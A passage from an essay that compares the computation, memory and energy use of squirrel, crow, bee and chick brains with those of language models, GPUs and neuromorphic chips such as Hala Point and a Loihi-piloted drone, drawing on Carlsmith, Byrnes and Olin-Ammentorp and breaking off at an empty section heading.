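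For the human brain, Byrnes prefers the lower end of the firing rates and, since not every neuron is a pyramidal cell, the lower end of the synapse range. He allows one FLOP per spike, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He calls this a very conservative upper bound because the saving from the calculator argument would lower it further. Scaling his figure down by neuron count gives about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s for a squirrel and a little under 2 × 10¹² for a crow.

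An engineer can save computation this way only by knowing what the neurons are calculating. People who wrote console emulators could play the original game and check that theirs looked the same. Neuroscientists are much further from a matching copy, even for the simplest animals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote his report, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. He also describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and change every part of it, but the methods didn't show how the chip processes information. An engineer who can't find the underlying calculation would have to copy more of the neurons' detail, which would take more FLOP/s, or invent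 another method.

### Running a squirrel and running a language model

Ergo has 55 billion active parameters, so by the rule of thumb for running an LLM, it needs 5.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s at an assumed 50 tokens per second. That is close to the middle of the squirrel's range. Thinking Machines' "Small" model, with 17 billion active parameters, would need 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s at the same speed. Even at Ergo's full speed of more than 400 tokens per second, generating one stream of text stays within the range for both animals. On these estimates, a running LLM does not use vastly more arithmetic than the brain of a squirrel or a crow.

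Byrnes's example of small hardware is a gaming graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 4090, which can perform about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is well above the middle of the range for either animal, but only about a fifth of the upper figure for the squirrel and an eighteenth of the upper figure for the crow.

A real machine would also waste some of that speed. At any given moment, most synapses in a brain receive no spike, and Carlsmith counts no computation for them. Ordinary AI hardware often multiplies by zero in such cases. A program that updated every squirrel synapse a thousand times a second, at one FLOP each, would need 4.5 × 10¹⁴ to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s even if no neuron fired. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem, and some chip designers are trying to avoid the multiplications by zero.

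### Do more neurons mean more intelligence?

Brains that do equal amounts of computation need not be equally capable. AI Impacts, a research group, tested whether animals with more neurons behave more intelligently, and whether the different arrangement of neurons in birds and primates matters. Its researchers chose two pairs of animals, each a bird and a primate with similar numbers of neurons. The squirrel monkey and the blue-and-yellow macaw have about 3.2 and 3.1 billion neurons, and the owl monkey and the grey parrot have about 1.5 and 1.6 billion. The researchers used journal articles to describe how each animal, or a close relative in its genus, behaves in the wild. Where they could, they removed details that would reveal which animals were birds.

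The survey's 83 participants were evidently 77 online workers who had understood the instructions and an earlier panel of six that included the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Chris Olah. They rated how complex the thinking behind each behaviour seemed, and which kinds of behaviour best indicated intelligence. With the ratings weighted accordingly, the two animals with more neurons scored higher, and neither birds nor primates scored higher overall.

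Nearly all of that advantage came from tool use, where the online workers rated the macaw and the squirrel monkey 3.6 to 3.7 points above the other two and 0.1 points apart. On navigation and choice of shelter, the owl monkey scored 1.5 points higher than the macaw, with half as many neurons. The three species compared on care of their young scored about the same.

The tool-use result is shaky because the researchers had found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools, so participants were comparing a description of tool use with a statement that there was none. Scientists have studied wild owl monkeys and grey parrots less than wild squirrel monkeys, and grey parrots can use tools in captivity. The participants were mostly not experts, and nobody had checked the method against other measures of animal intelligence. Four kinds of animal are also too few to separate the effect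 of neuron count from other differences between species. AI Impacts claims only weak support for the idea that birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons have similar abilities.

Neuron counts are an even worse guide to what a single task requires. Byrnes estimates that a honeybee has perhaps a million neurons and a billion synapses, for which the counting method yields only 10⁸ to 10¹¹ FLOP/s. If bumblebees are similar, the five that learned to open the two-step box from a demonstrator had a few hundred times fewer neurons than a squirrel. Byrnes also quotes Christiano's 2018 remark that a computer with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's can play chess much better than any person. Byrnes guesses that such a program needs fewer than 50 million parameters, a twentieth of the number of synapses in a honeybee. A system built only for tool use or only for route-finding might therefore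 need far less computation than a whole squirrel brain. There would be less room for such reductions in a system that had to do everything on the yardstick and control a body.

### The gap in training

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so a squirrel's brain performs roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ to 1.4 × 10²² FLOP per year. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which equals 35,000 to 350 million years of computation by a squirrel's brain. A single current AI chip at full speed could do one year of that computation in between 24 minutes and five and a half months. The ranges of compute used to run animal brains and LLMs overlap, so the big difference between them is in training.

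The comparison makes the squirrel look more efficient than it is, because a squirrel learns only about its own patch of woodland, while an LLM learns about almost everything people write about. The squirrel's figure also excludes the evolution that shaped its brain.

Other kinds of AI models can also take a lot of compute to train. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more.

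Byrnes makes a similar comparison for people. Turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, that training might take several hundred million times as much computation as a year of use. The ratio varies a good deal with the model and its speed. For the Ergo-shaped model in the earlier example, training takes as much computation as about 38,000 years of use at 50 tokens per second, which is far below Karnofsky's figure but still nearly 2,000 times the engineer's ratio.

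The brain's ratio of training computation to running computation is low almost by definition. If a brain works at about the same rate throughout life, its training computation, measured in years of use, equals its age, which was about six years for the squirrels that remembered the lever box. An AI developer can exceed that limit by training a model on many chips at once.

That does not explain why a brain learns enough in so short a time. Byrnes says he has no great answer and that different algorithms are simply different. Carl Shulman, another researcher, has suggested that people die long before their brains have learned all they could. If the rules developers use to match a model's size to its training data applied to a human brain, it would keep benefiting from experience for millions of years. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it is most of the explanation.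 People's skills tend to level off with practice, which would be odd if they had used only a tiny part of their capacity to learn.

If a machine could learn as a brain does, the computer that ran an artificial squirrel could also train it from scratch. Neuroscientists don't agree on how brains learn, but three of those Carlsmith consulted favoured estimates in which learning only about doubles the computation a brain needs. The computer would therefore be powerful enough for the training, but we lack a learning method that gets as much from a year of experience as a squirrel does.

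### Does every synapse need its own memory?

All these estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and can access it quickly. In a brain, a synapse both stores its strength and uses it, so that value doesn't have to be moved. A graphics card has to fetch data from memory that is separate from its arithmetic circuits. Jacob Cannell, whom Byrnes quotes, points out that a card from around 2022 could perform up to 10¹⁵ simple operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes per second from memory.

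Byrnes thinks 10¹² bytes per second is plenty, because he believes a brain stores far less than its number of synapses suggests. He guesses that at least a tenth of the human cortex holds the kind of knowledge an LLM also has, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. Judging by the size of LLMs, he thinks this knowledge would compress into about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10¹¹ bits (roughly 10 gigabytes), which is a thousandth of a bit for each of its 10¹⁴ synapses. At 10¹² bytes per second, a graphics card could read all of it about 100 times a second.

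A brain might use so many synapses to store so little information because the synapses also do the calculating. If a thousand different calculations use the same fact, the brain may need a thousand copies of it. In the visual cortex, each small patch handles its own part of the scene and probably has to learn separately how to detect an edge. An artificial network can learn this once and use the same parameters everywhere in the image.

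In June 2024, Byrnes added two corrections, the first based on people with extraordinary memories. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which might take 3 gigabytes or much more, depending on how he stored them. Byrnes raised his limit from 10 gigabytes to 100. The card would then take a tenth of a second to read that much data, and a brain at the limit would not fit in the card's own 24 gigabytes of memory.

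Byrnes's second correction was that he had confused the information a learner ends up with and the capacity it needs while learning. He now suggests that a brain keeps track of a huge number of ideas about the world, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one of them. This would fit a common experience in AI, where training a large network and then compressing it works better than training a small one from the start.

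Cannell objects that the hardware needed depends more on memory than on arithmetic. He argues that, because of memory requirements, training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics cards instead of one. According to Byrnes's summary, Cannell also argues that fitting the brain's knowledge into less memory would greatly increase the computation needed to use it.

Byrnes replies with a rough comparison to GPT-3, an LLM from 2020. If a tenth of the cortex does similar work and one thought takes 0.3 seconds, his figures give 3 × 10¹² FLOP per thought. He estimates that one step of prediction and learning in GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the compact system would use ten times as much computation per thought as GPT-3 uses per step. His GPT-3 figure looks low. The rule of thumb for training gives about 10¹² FLOP per token for a model with 175 billion parameters, which reduces the ratio to about three.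 The comparison also treats a thought and a token as equivalent, so it is weak evidence either way.

The dispute makes a large difference for animals. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, and assuming that Byrnes's human figures scale down in proportion, the memory needed is:

| Storage per synapse | Grey squirrel | Crow |
|---|---|---|
| One byte | 450 gigabytes | 1.5 terabytes |
| 0.01 bits (Byrnes's limit in 2024) | 560 megabytes | 1.9 gigabytes |
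| 0.001 bits (Byrnes's limit in 2023) | 56 megabytes | 190 megabytes |

At one byte per synapse and 1,000 synapses per neuron, a squirrel's brain would fill the memory of 19 RTX 4090 cards and a crow's would fill 63. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, each would need ten times as many cards. At either of Byrnes's limits, both would fit in the memory of an ordinary phone. His second correction means that these smaller figures are safest to apply to a system that has stopped learning. A machine that kept learning throughout its life, as Sutton wants, would also need the spare capacity.

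## Measuring the energy used by brains, data centres and brain-like chips

Estimates of the computation in an animal's brain vary by a factor of 10,000. The brain's energy use is much easier to measure, because the brain runs mainly on glucose and a scanner can track how fast the tissue absorbs it.

### A crow's brain in watts

Work on pigeons offers a way to check Zhu's unsourced figure of 0.1 to 0.2 watts. In *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*, von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) measured how much glucose each gram of pigeon brain uses. They injected ten birds with a radioactive substance resembling glucose, tracked it in the brain with a scanner and took blood samples. They then used an earlier count of neurons per gram to calculate how much glucose a single neuron uses, as Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those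 of Mammals* explains.

In awake pigeons, 100 grams of brain tissue would burn 27.29 micromoles of glucose per minute, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Bird Neurons Use Three Times Less Glucose Than Mammalian Neurons*. (A micromole is a fixed number of molecules.) That comes to 1.86 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles per neuron, about a third of the mammalian average. For a crow with the rook's 1.5 billion neurons:

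1. 1.5 × 10⁹ neurons × 1.86 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles = 2.8 micromoles of glucose per minute.
2. Burning one micromole of glucose releases about 2.8 joules, so the brain uses 7.8 joules per minute.
3. Dividing by 60 seconds gives 0.13 watts.

Brain weight gives a second, rougher check on Zhu's figure. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022) puts the brains of crows and parrots at about 10 to 20 grams. At the pigeon's rate per gram, a brain that size would use 0.13 to 0.25 watts, so Zhu's figure looks about right. But both checks rely on the same pigeon scans, and in 2022 crows were among the birds von Eugen still hoped to study.

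A squirrel's brain uses almost the same power as a crow's, about 0.12 watts, if each of its 450 million neurons uses the average amount of energy for a mammal. The crow has three times as many neurons for that energy, but it is less clear whether it also gets three times the computation, because a neuron that uses less energy may also do less. Von Eugen thinks the difference in energy use per neuron between birds and mammals is too large to be explained by the small size of birds' neurons alone, and suggests that birds' warmer bodies or the layout of their brains may help explain it. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who worked on the older neuron counts, told Scientific American that the difference is to be expected from how the neurons are packed. She thinks birds may have adapted to a limited energy supply.

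### One answer and one training run

Among the companies that run LLMs, Google has published the most complete measurement of energy use. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power drawn by the machines behind the Gemini assistant and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, and the processors and memory around them used 0.06 Wh. Idle reserve machines used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion together used another 0.02 Wh.

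Google uses "median" in an unusual sense here. It ranked its models by their average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt, so a minority of very long requests hardly affects the result. TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* was still citing the figure in November 2026 and noted that no independent body had verified it. The figure also dates quickly, since a median prompt used 33 times as much energy a year before Google's measurement. Improvements to the models account for most of the fall.

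The newest comparison, *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), gives a similar answer. Bahi collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them so that each covers the servers and the running of the building. His central figure for a short chat answer is 0.34 Wh, and five estimates for standard commercial systems fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. When a model writes out hidden intermediate steps before it answers, the figure rises to 4.7 Wh. One task delegated to a coding agent, which may call the model many times, takes about 150 Wh. These two higher figures are weakly supported, because the one for reasoning comes almost entirely from a single modelling study and the one for agents from an analyst's own usage logs.

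*Energy-Efficient Domain-Specific Artificial Intelligence Models and Agents* (Chatterjee, Jha and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate that training GPT-4, a model from 2023, took 50 to 60 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The training energy of newer models has to be estimated from compute. An AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at top speed draws roughly 1,000 watts, including its share of the server's power, so it performs about 10¹² FLOP per joule. Assuming the chips that trained Grok 4 averaged 40% of their top speed, its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training took about 350 GWh, excluding cooling.

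| Use of energy | Amount | Would run a crow's brain for | Would run a human brain for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 1.8 hours | 43 seconds |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 2.6 hours | 1 minute |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 36 hours | 14 minutes |
| One coding-agent task | 150 Wh | 48 days | 7.5 hours |
| Training GPT-4 | 55 GWh | 48 million years | 310,000 years |
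| Training Grok 4 | 350 GWh | 300 million years | 2 million years |

Training a model takes far more energy than producing a single answer, but a popular model gives many answers. Grok 4's estimated training energy would be enough for about a trillion short answers, nearly three years' output for a service that gives a billion a day. Reasoning and agents would use that energy much faster. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) puts running a model at up to 90% of its lifetime energy use.

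These amounts can vary between systems of similar ability. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), several freely downloadable models scored above 80% on AIME, an American mathematics contest. The energy their chips used per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 Wh, depending on the model and hardware.

### Twenty watts against a data centre

Writers on AI often contrast the human brain's 20 watts with the consumption of data centres. Chatterjee and colleagues compare the 20 watts with the 50 to 60 gigawatt-hours used to train GPT-4, but this compares power with total energy. A 20-watt brain uses about 4.4 megawatt-hours over 25 years, so training GPT-4 took as much energy as about 12,500 brains use in that time. The gap is real, but far more than 12,500 people use a popular model once it is trained.

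The energy used to run a model also looks different when divided among its users. By Bahi's figures, a billion short answers a day need about 14 megawatts, but a person who asks for five a day accounts for only 0.07 watts on average, about half the power a crow's brain uses. Someone who asks for twenty short answers and delegates ten agent tasks every day accounts for 63 watts, about three times the 20 watts a human brain uses. Whether the model or the brain uses less power therefore depends on how much work each person gives the model.

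In *More than MACs*, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) tried to compare brains and LLMs on the same work by estimating the energy each uses per word. People talk at about 200 words per minute, or one word every 0.3 seconds, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. For the LLMs, he used published measurements of 12 models running on recent Nvidia data-centre chips and counted each word as two tokens. The LLMs used noticeably less energy per word than the brain.

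That result somewhat favours the machines, because the measurements cover mainly the AI chips. Bahi's figure for a whole system, 0.34 Wh, is about 1,200 joules for 250 to 500 tokens. At two tokens per word, that is 5 to 10 joules per word, roughly what a person uses. But Olin-Ammentorp counts all the brain's energy use towards speech, although the brain is also seeing, balancing the body and keeping it alive. He replies that a brain cannot switch these jobs off. One could equally count the whole body, which uses about 100 watts, and get 30 joules per word. Crows don't produce text, so we can learn little from this comparison about how much energy a machine needs to work out how to use a stick.

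The per-task estimates in Bahi's collection also leave out the energy used to manufacture chips, and the figures for brains leave out the food it took to grow them. Google did count manufacturing in its carbon figures, where it and other sources besides purchased electricity made up roughly three-tenths of emissions per prompt. Manufacturing's share of the energy may well be smaller, because Google's purchases of clean energy reduce electricity's share of the emissions.

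The energy gap between brains and LLMs is larger for learning than for talking. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that 25 years of a human life take about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train an LLM with 10 billion parameters, even when he counts the whole body's 100-watt power use toward learning. He thinks the gap is partly because a brain changes only the regions involved in an experience, while standard training adjusts every parameter in the network.

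### Why one user costs more than many

The low energy per word also depends on serving many people at once, because of how chips store data. The Nvidia H100, one of the chips in Olin-Ammentorp's comparison, has about 50 megabytes of cache, which is fast memory close to its arithmetic circuits. It keeps everything else in 80 gigabytes of slower memory, which sits in separate packages and can deliver 3.3 terabytes per second.

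Suppose the chip runs an LLM with 10 billion parameters at one byte each. To produce one token for one user, it has to fetch all 10 gigabytes, which takes about 3 milliseconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the arithmetic takes about 0.02 milliseconds. So the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time, and most of the energy for that token goes on moving data and keeping the chip switched on. A larger cache would help, but each bit of cache needs six transistors, and these memory cells have hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips.

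Developers get round this by batching, in which the chip fetches a parameter once and uses it for many people's requests. Olin-Ammentorp describes the saving with a simple formula:

energy per token ≈ m + k/b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to fetch the parameters once, and m is the extra energy for each request. If k were 100 times m, a token in a batch of one would use 101m, but each token in a batch of 100 would use only 2m. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token.

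Energy use per token also depends on the workload. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports that an agent working through a task one step at a time used 63 times as much energy per token as a fully loaded server. The agent's pauses to use tools contributed to the difference, as did the growing amount of text it had to reread.

An artificial crow would resemble that lone agent. It has one body and one stream of sensations, and it can't wait for other requests to arrive before it acts. A data centre could steer a thousand artificial crows by radio and spread the energy use across them, but then none of them would be running on small hardware. Using a small computer doesn't bring the power down to a crow's level either. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters running on consumer hardware used 98.6 joules per prompt, enough to run a crow's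 brain for under 13 minutes. A model with 4 billion parameters that reasoned before answering used 3,590 joules, and the graphics card drew 124 watts while it worked, nearly a thousand times the power of a crow's brain.

A brain avoids this fetching, but a chip that kept every synapse's strength in place would need a lot of memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates 4.7 bits per synapse. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, the chip would need about 260 gigabytes for a squirrel and 880 for a crow. The largest of the 170 AI chips and systems he surveyed holds 288 gigabytes. Byrnes's storage estimates are much lower and would mostly remove the problem.

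### Operations per joule

Whether a brain is more efficient than a chip or just computes less depends on which estimate of its computation we use. Dividing the earlier FLOP/s figures by 0.13 watts for the crow and 0.12 for the squirrel gives the following:

| Estimate of brain computation | Squirrel, FLOP per joule | Crow, FLOP per joule | Crow compared with a chip at 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 × 10¹² | About equal |
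| Middle | 4 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | About 100 times better |
| High | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | About 10,000 times better |

If the low estimate is right, data-centre chips already match the energy efficiency of a crow's brain and exceed that of a squirrel's. An artificial crow brain could then run on about 0.15 watts using today's best chip technology, if engineers could make a chip that small and keep it fully used. At the high estimate, it would need about 1,500 watts.

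Olin-Ammentorp made the same calculation for the human brain, counting one operation for each spike that reaches a synapse, and got 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI systems in his survey fall below the lower figure, but some that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it. He thinks chips could close the gap within a decade if current trends continue. If he had counted 100 operations per spike, Carlsmith's high figure, the brain would still be far ahead.

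People also disagree about how much more energy-efficient than a brain any machine could be. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at a bird's body temperature. Based on Carlsmith's range of spike counts, a crow's brain uses 3 million to 300 million times that much energy for each spike that reaches a synapse. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued along these lines that brains are roughly half a million times less efficient than physics allows.

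Jacob Cannell disagreed in a 2022 essay, *Brain Efficiency*. He thinks brains are close to the practical limit of energy efficiency. He pointed out that a synapse handles a graded signal worth several bits, that a reliable signal must be well above thermal noise, and that brains use much of their energy to carry signals from place to place. Critics replied that his figure for the energy needed to carry signals applies to particular kinds of wire and is not a law of physics. The outcome matters for machines that aim to be far more efficient than brains, but much less for an artificial crow, which only has to be as efficient as a real one.

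### Machines with a billion artificial neurons

Neuromorphic chips imitate how brains save energy. Each core keeps the strengths of its synapses in memory beside the circuits that use them, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from elsewhere. The chip's artificial neurons communicate by spikes, and a synapse triggers a calculation only when a spike arrives, which avoids the multiplications by zero that ordinary hardware performs.

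Two of the largest machines built from brain-like chips have about as many neurons as a crow. Intel announced Hala Point in 2024 and installed it at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses on 1,152 chips, fits in a box the size of a microwave oven, and draws up to 2,600 watts. Zhejiang University in China followed in 2025 with Darwin Monkey, which has about 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses on 960 chips and draws around 2,000 watts.

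At its maximum, Hala Point draws about 26,000 times as much power per neuron as a crow's brain. Part of the difference is due to speed, as Intel says the machine can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. After correcting for speed, the difference is still about 1,300-fold. Hala Point also has only about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, compared with at least 1,000 in the estimates for a crow.

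Intel claims better efficiency for ordinary neural networks. It reports more than 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, which is within Olin-Ammentorp's range for the human brain. It says its chips can reach this without processing inputs in batches, which would suit a robot with a single stream of sensor data. But the figure applies to networks in which most connections are missing and most neurons are inactive, so a dense network would be less efficient.

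Neither Intel nor the team at Zhejiang University has announced that its machine can do anything like joining two sticks to reach food or learning a new puzzle in a few trials, as crows can. Intel presented Hala Point as a research system for scientific and engineering problems and for more efficient AI. The Zhejiang team said that Darwin Monkey had run a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to solve mathematics problems and generate text, and had made preliminary simulations of the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques.

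This is strong evidence that having as many neurons as a crow is not enough to produce a crow's abilities. It is much weaker evidence about what the hardware can do, because nobody has had the right program to run on it. Nobody had the right program for the worm's 302 neurons either when Carlsmith wrote.

### A drone with a neuromorphic pilot

The best example of a neuromorphic chip controlling a body comes from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. In *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (2024), Federico Paredes-Vallés, Jesse Hagenaars and colleagues used Intel's first-generation Loihi chip to fly a small quadcopter. Its camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so it sends little data when nothing moves. A network of 28,800 artificial neurons estimates the drone's motion from these changes, and a final layer converts the estimate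 into commands for the flight controls.

The researchers trained the two parts separately. The vision network learned from unlabelled recordings made with the camera. An evolutionary algorithm trained the control layer in a simulator by varying its settings and keeping the versions that flew best. The system worked on the real drone without further training. It could hover, land and move sideways, even while turning.

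The chip drew 0.94 watts when idle and only 7 to 12 milliwatts more when it ran the network at 200 updates per second. In the university's own comparison, a small conventional graphics chip ran the same network only 25 times per second and needed about 2 watts on top of its idle power. The brain-like chip's total power use is less impressive, because its 0.94 watts of idle power is already about seven times what a crow's brain uses. Even without counting idle power, the chip used nearly 3,000 times as much power per neuron as a pigeon's brain.

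The drone did much less than a bird does. It looked down at a textured surface, estimated its own motion and followed commands that set its speed in each direction. It didn't choose a destination, avoid obstacles or learn during the flight. Neuromorphic hardware can already do a narrow job in controlling a body at about one watt, but the drone met none of the other four parts of the yardstick.

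## The same tests given to animals and machines

Nobody has set the Delft drone and a crow the same task, so we cannot tell from their power use which solves problems with less energy. A few researchers have tried to address this by giving an animal and a machine the same test, or the most similar tests they could find.

### Honeybees and image classifiers

In 2021 Eleni Shor, a former Open Philanthropy intern who posted online as guicost, used results from published experiments to compare how well honeybees and artificial neural networks recognise a kind of picture from a single example.

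Zhang and colleagues published the bee study in 2004. A bee entered a maze and saw a sample picture of a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem or a landscape. Further in, it faced four pictures, each with a tube beside it, and only the tube by the matching picture led to sugar solution. The bees practised for three days with exact copies of the sample, and each made about 80 rewarded visits. Then the researchers put up four new pictures, and the bee had to pick the one of the same kind as the sample. It landed on the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The bees had done no better with exact copies, probably because the pictures looked tiny from where they made their choice. Shor estimates that a bee saw each one at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels.

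Shor compared the bees with a network that Lee and colleagues described in 2019. Given one 32-by-32-pixel example of each of five kinds of picture, it sorted new pictures correctly 72.8% of the time. Shor estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five choices instead of four. Other networks scored up to about 90%, but Shor wanted the one closest to the bees.

The calculation uses the middle of Carlsmith's ranges for the cost of a spike and of a neuron:

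1. A honeybee has about a billion synapses. At 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike, they take 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
2. Working out when each of its million neurons fires takes 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or another 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.
3. About a third of the neurons are in the mushroom bodies, which do much of a bee's visual processing and learning. A third of the total is about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
4. If the bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.
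5. The network uses about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP per picture, a thousand times less.

Several of these numbers are guesses. Shor calculated that a visit to the maze lasted at most 30 seconds, then chose five seconds for the decision "somewhat arbitrarily". If a bee decides in half a second, the network's advantage falls to a factor of 100. Using the low and high ends of Carlsmith's ranges, with everything else unchanged, gives factors of about 17 and 90,000. The network has an advantage in all these cases, but its size is very uncertain.

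The comparison also covers only running compute. It leaves out the bee's evolution and the compute used to train the network on many labelled pictures before the test.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that we should expect a network trained for one task to beat an animal that evolved to do many. A bee also uses its eyes to detect movement and judge depth, while the network needs only the features that help it sort pictures. Shah suspected that bees would cope better than the network with very different images, such as stylised drawings. He added that a bee may know the right answer but fly elsewhere because it wants something else, in which case 60% understates what it can recognise.

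Shor had already said that the bee's wider abilities were probably the largest bias in the comparison, but did not know how to correct for it. Shor agreed with Shah about unfamiliar images, because bees classify abstract shapes well. In one study, bees told symmetrical patterns from asymmetrical ones with about 85% accuracy.

Shor wanted to estimate how much compute an AI would need to transform the economy. Taken at face value, the bee result suggests 1,000 times less than a human brain uses. Shah guessed that the factor should be about 20, but he called this a wild guess, and it was about people. Reducing the middle estimate for a squirrel by the same factor would lower it from 4.5 × 10¹² to about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

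Shor thought the bees were the better learners. They had practised only with identical pictures, yet they later matched pictures by kind. They may have learned some of this during the test, because correct choices still earned sugar and each bee made about 28 visits. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit this by testing two visits at a time and returning the bees to the old task in between.

Bees may also save computation by moving. In 2025 researchers at Sheffield and Queen Mary University of London built a model of the bee's visual system that scans patterns as a bee does in flight. According to the University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI*, the model's neurons became tuned to particular directions of movement through repeated exposure alone, without rewards. The model distinguished a plus sign from a multiplication sign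 much better when it scanned only the lower half of each pattern, as real bees do. A small version could also recognise human faces. Lars Chittka, one of the researchers, called the number of neurons needed "staggeringly small", but the announcement doesn't include that number or the model's accuracy. The result suggests that a robot could use a smaller network if it chose well where to look, but it would also have to control its movement.

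### Chicks and networks raised in the same room

Shor could not control what the bees had seen before the experiment. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University avoided this problem by hatching chicks in darkness and raising each one alone in a white box with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a computer-generated shape that rocked through 60 degrees on one of the screens. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see, which is called imprinting, so they stayed near the shape. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other. The familiar object appeared from 12 angles, 11 of them new. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time beside the familiar object, and the chicks succeeded from all 11 new angles.

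Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, gave artificial networks a similar upbringing. They rebuilt the box in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera around it at about a chick's height, and trained networks on nothing but the resulting pictures. The networks had no labels to learn from. Some of them learned from time instead, on the principle that two pictures taken a moment apart probably show the same thing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and training reduces this quantity:

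loss = −log [ (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ)) / Σ e^(sₖ/τ) ]

s₁ and s₂ measure how similar the current picture's list is to the lists for the next two pictures. The sum covers all the other pictures in the same batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the formula separates similar from dissimilar lists. The loss falls when neighbouring pictures get similar lists and the rest get different ones, so the network learns to describe different sides of the turning object in similar ways.

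After training, the researchers froze each network and added a simple classifier that used its output to tell the two objects apart. They tested the classifier on angles it had not seen, where guessing would score 50%.

| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of each picture | 60.1% | 88.9% |
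| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of each picture | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The 34-layer network scored 76% before any training, so some of its ability came from its design. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors all over an image, which helps it recognise a shape wherever it appears. Its engineers had in effect given it some built-in structure, much as an animal inherits some.

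Transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs, have much less built-in knowledge of space and a reputation for needing enormous amounts of data. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) trained them in the same virtual box, and all but the smallest clearly matched or beat the chicks. Convolutional networks that also learned from time scored 7.3% higher than the main transformer design.

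The classifier gave the networks some help that the chicks did not have, because it learned from labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 angles. The networks still scored well above chance when the classifier was trained on only one angle. In 2024, Pandey and colleagues also ran a version without labels, in which they trained each network to redraw its training pictures and measured its errors on new ones. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers redrew the familiar object more accurately than the unfamiliar one, so they too had learned something about its shape that carried over to new angles.

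Whether the networks needed more data than the chicks depends on how one counts repeated pictures. The largest training set had 80,000 pictures. If a young brain learns from ten pictures a second and sleeps half the time, a chick takes in that many in about four hours and some 3 million in its first week. The networks therefore needed less data if each picture counts only once. But they went through their pictures 100 times, so they processed up to 8 million, more than the chick saw in the week. The rate of ten pictures a second is a rough estimate, and the researchers say that their field has no established way to match the number of pictures a network gets to the number an animal sees.

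Either way, the training took very little compute. The 18-layer networks learned from 10,000 pictures. Training for 100 rounds took roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, scaling from the figure Shor used for a network of that type and allowing for two altered copies of each picture. A current AI chip at full speed could do that in about a second. So the training claim holds easily for this one skill, and the training used no language.

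### When the machine has to act

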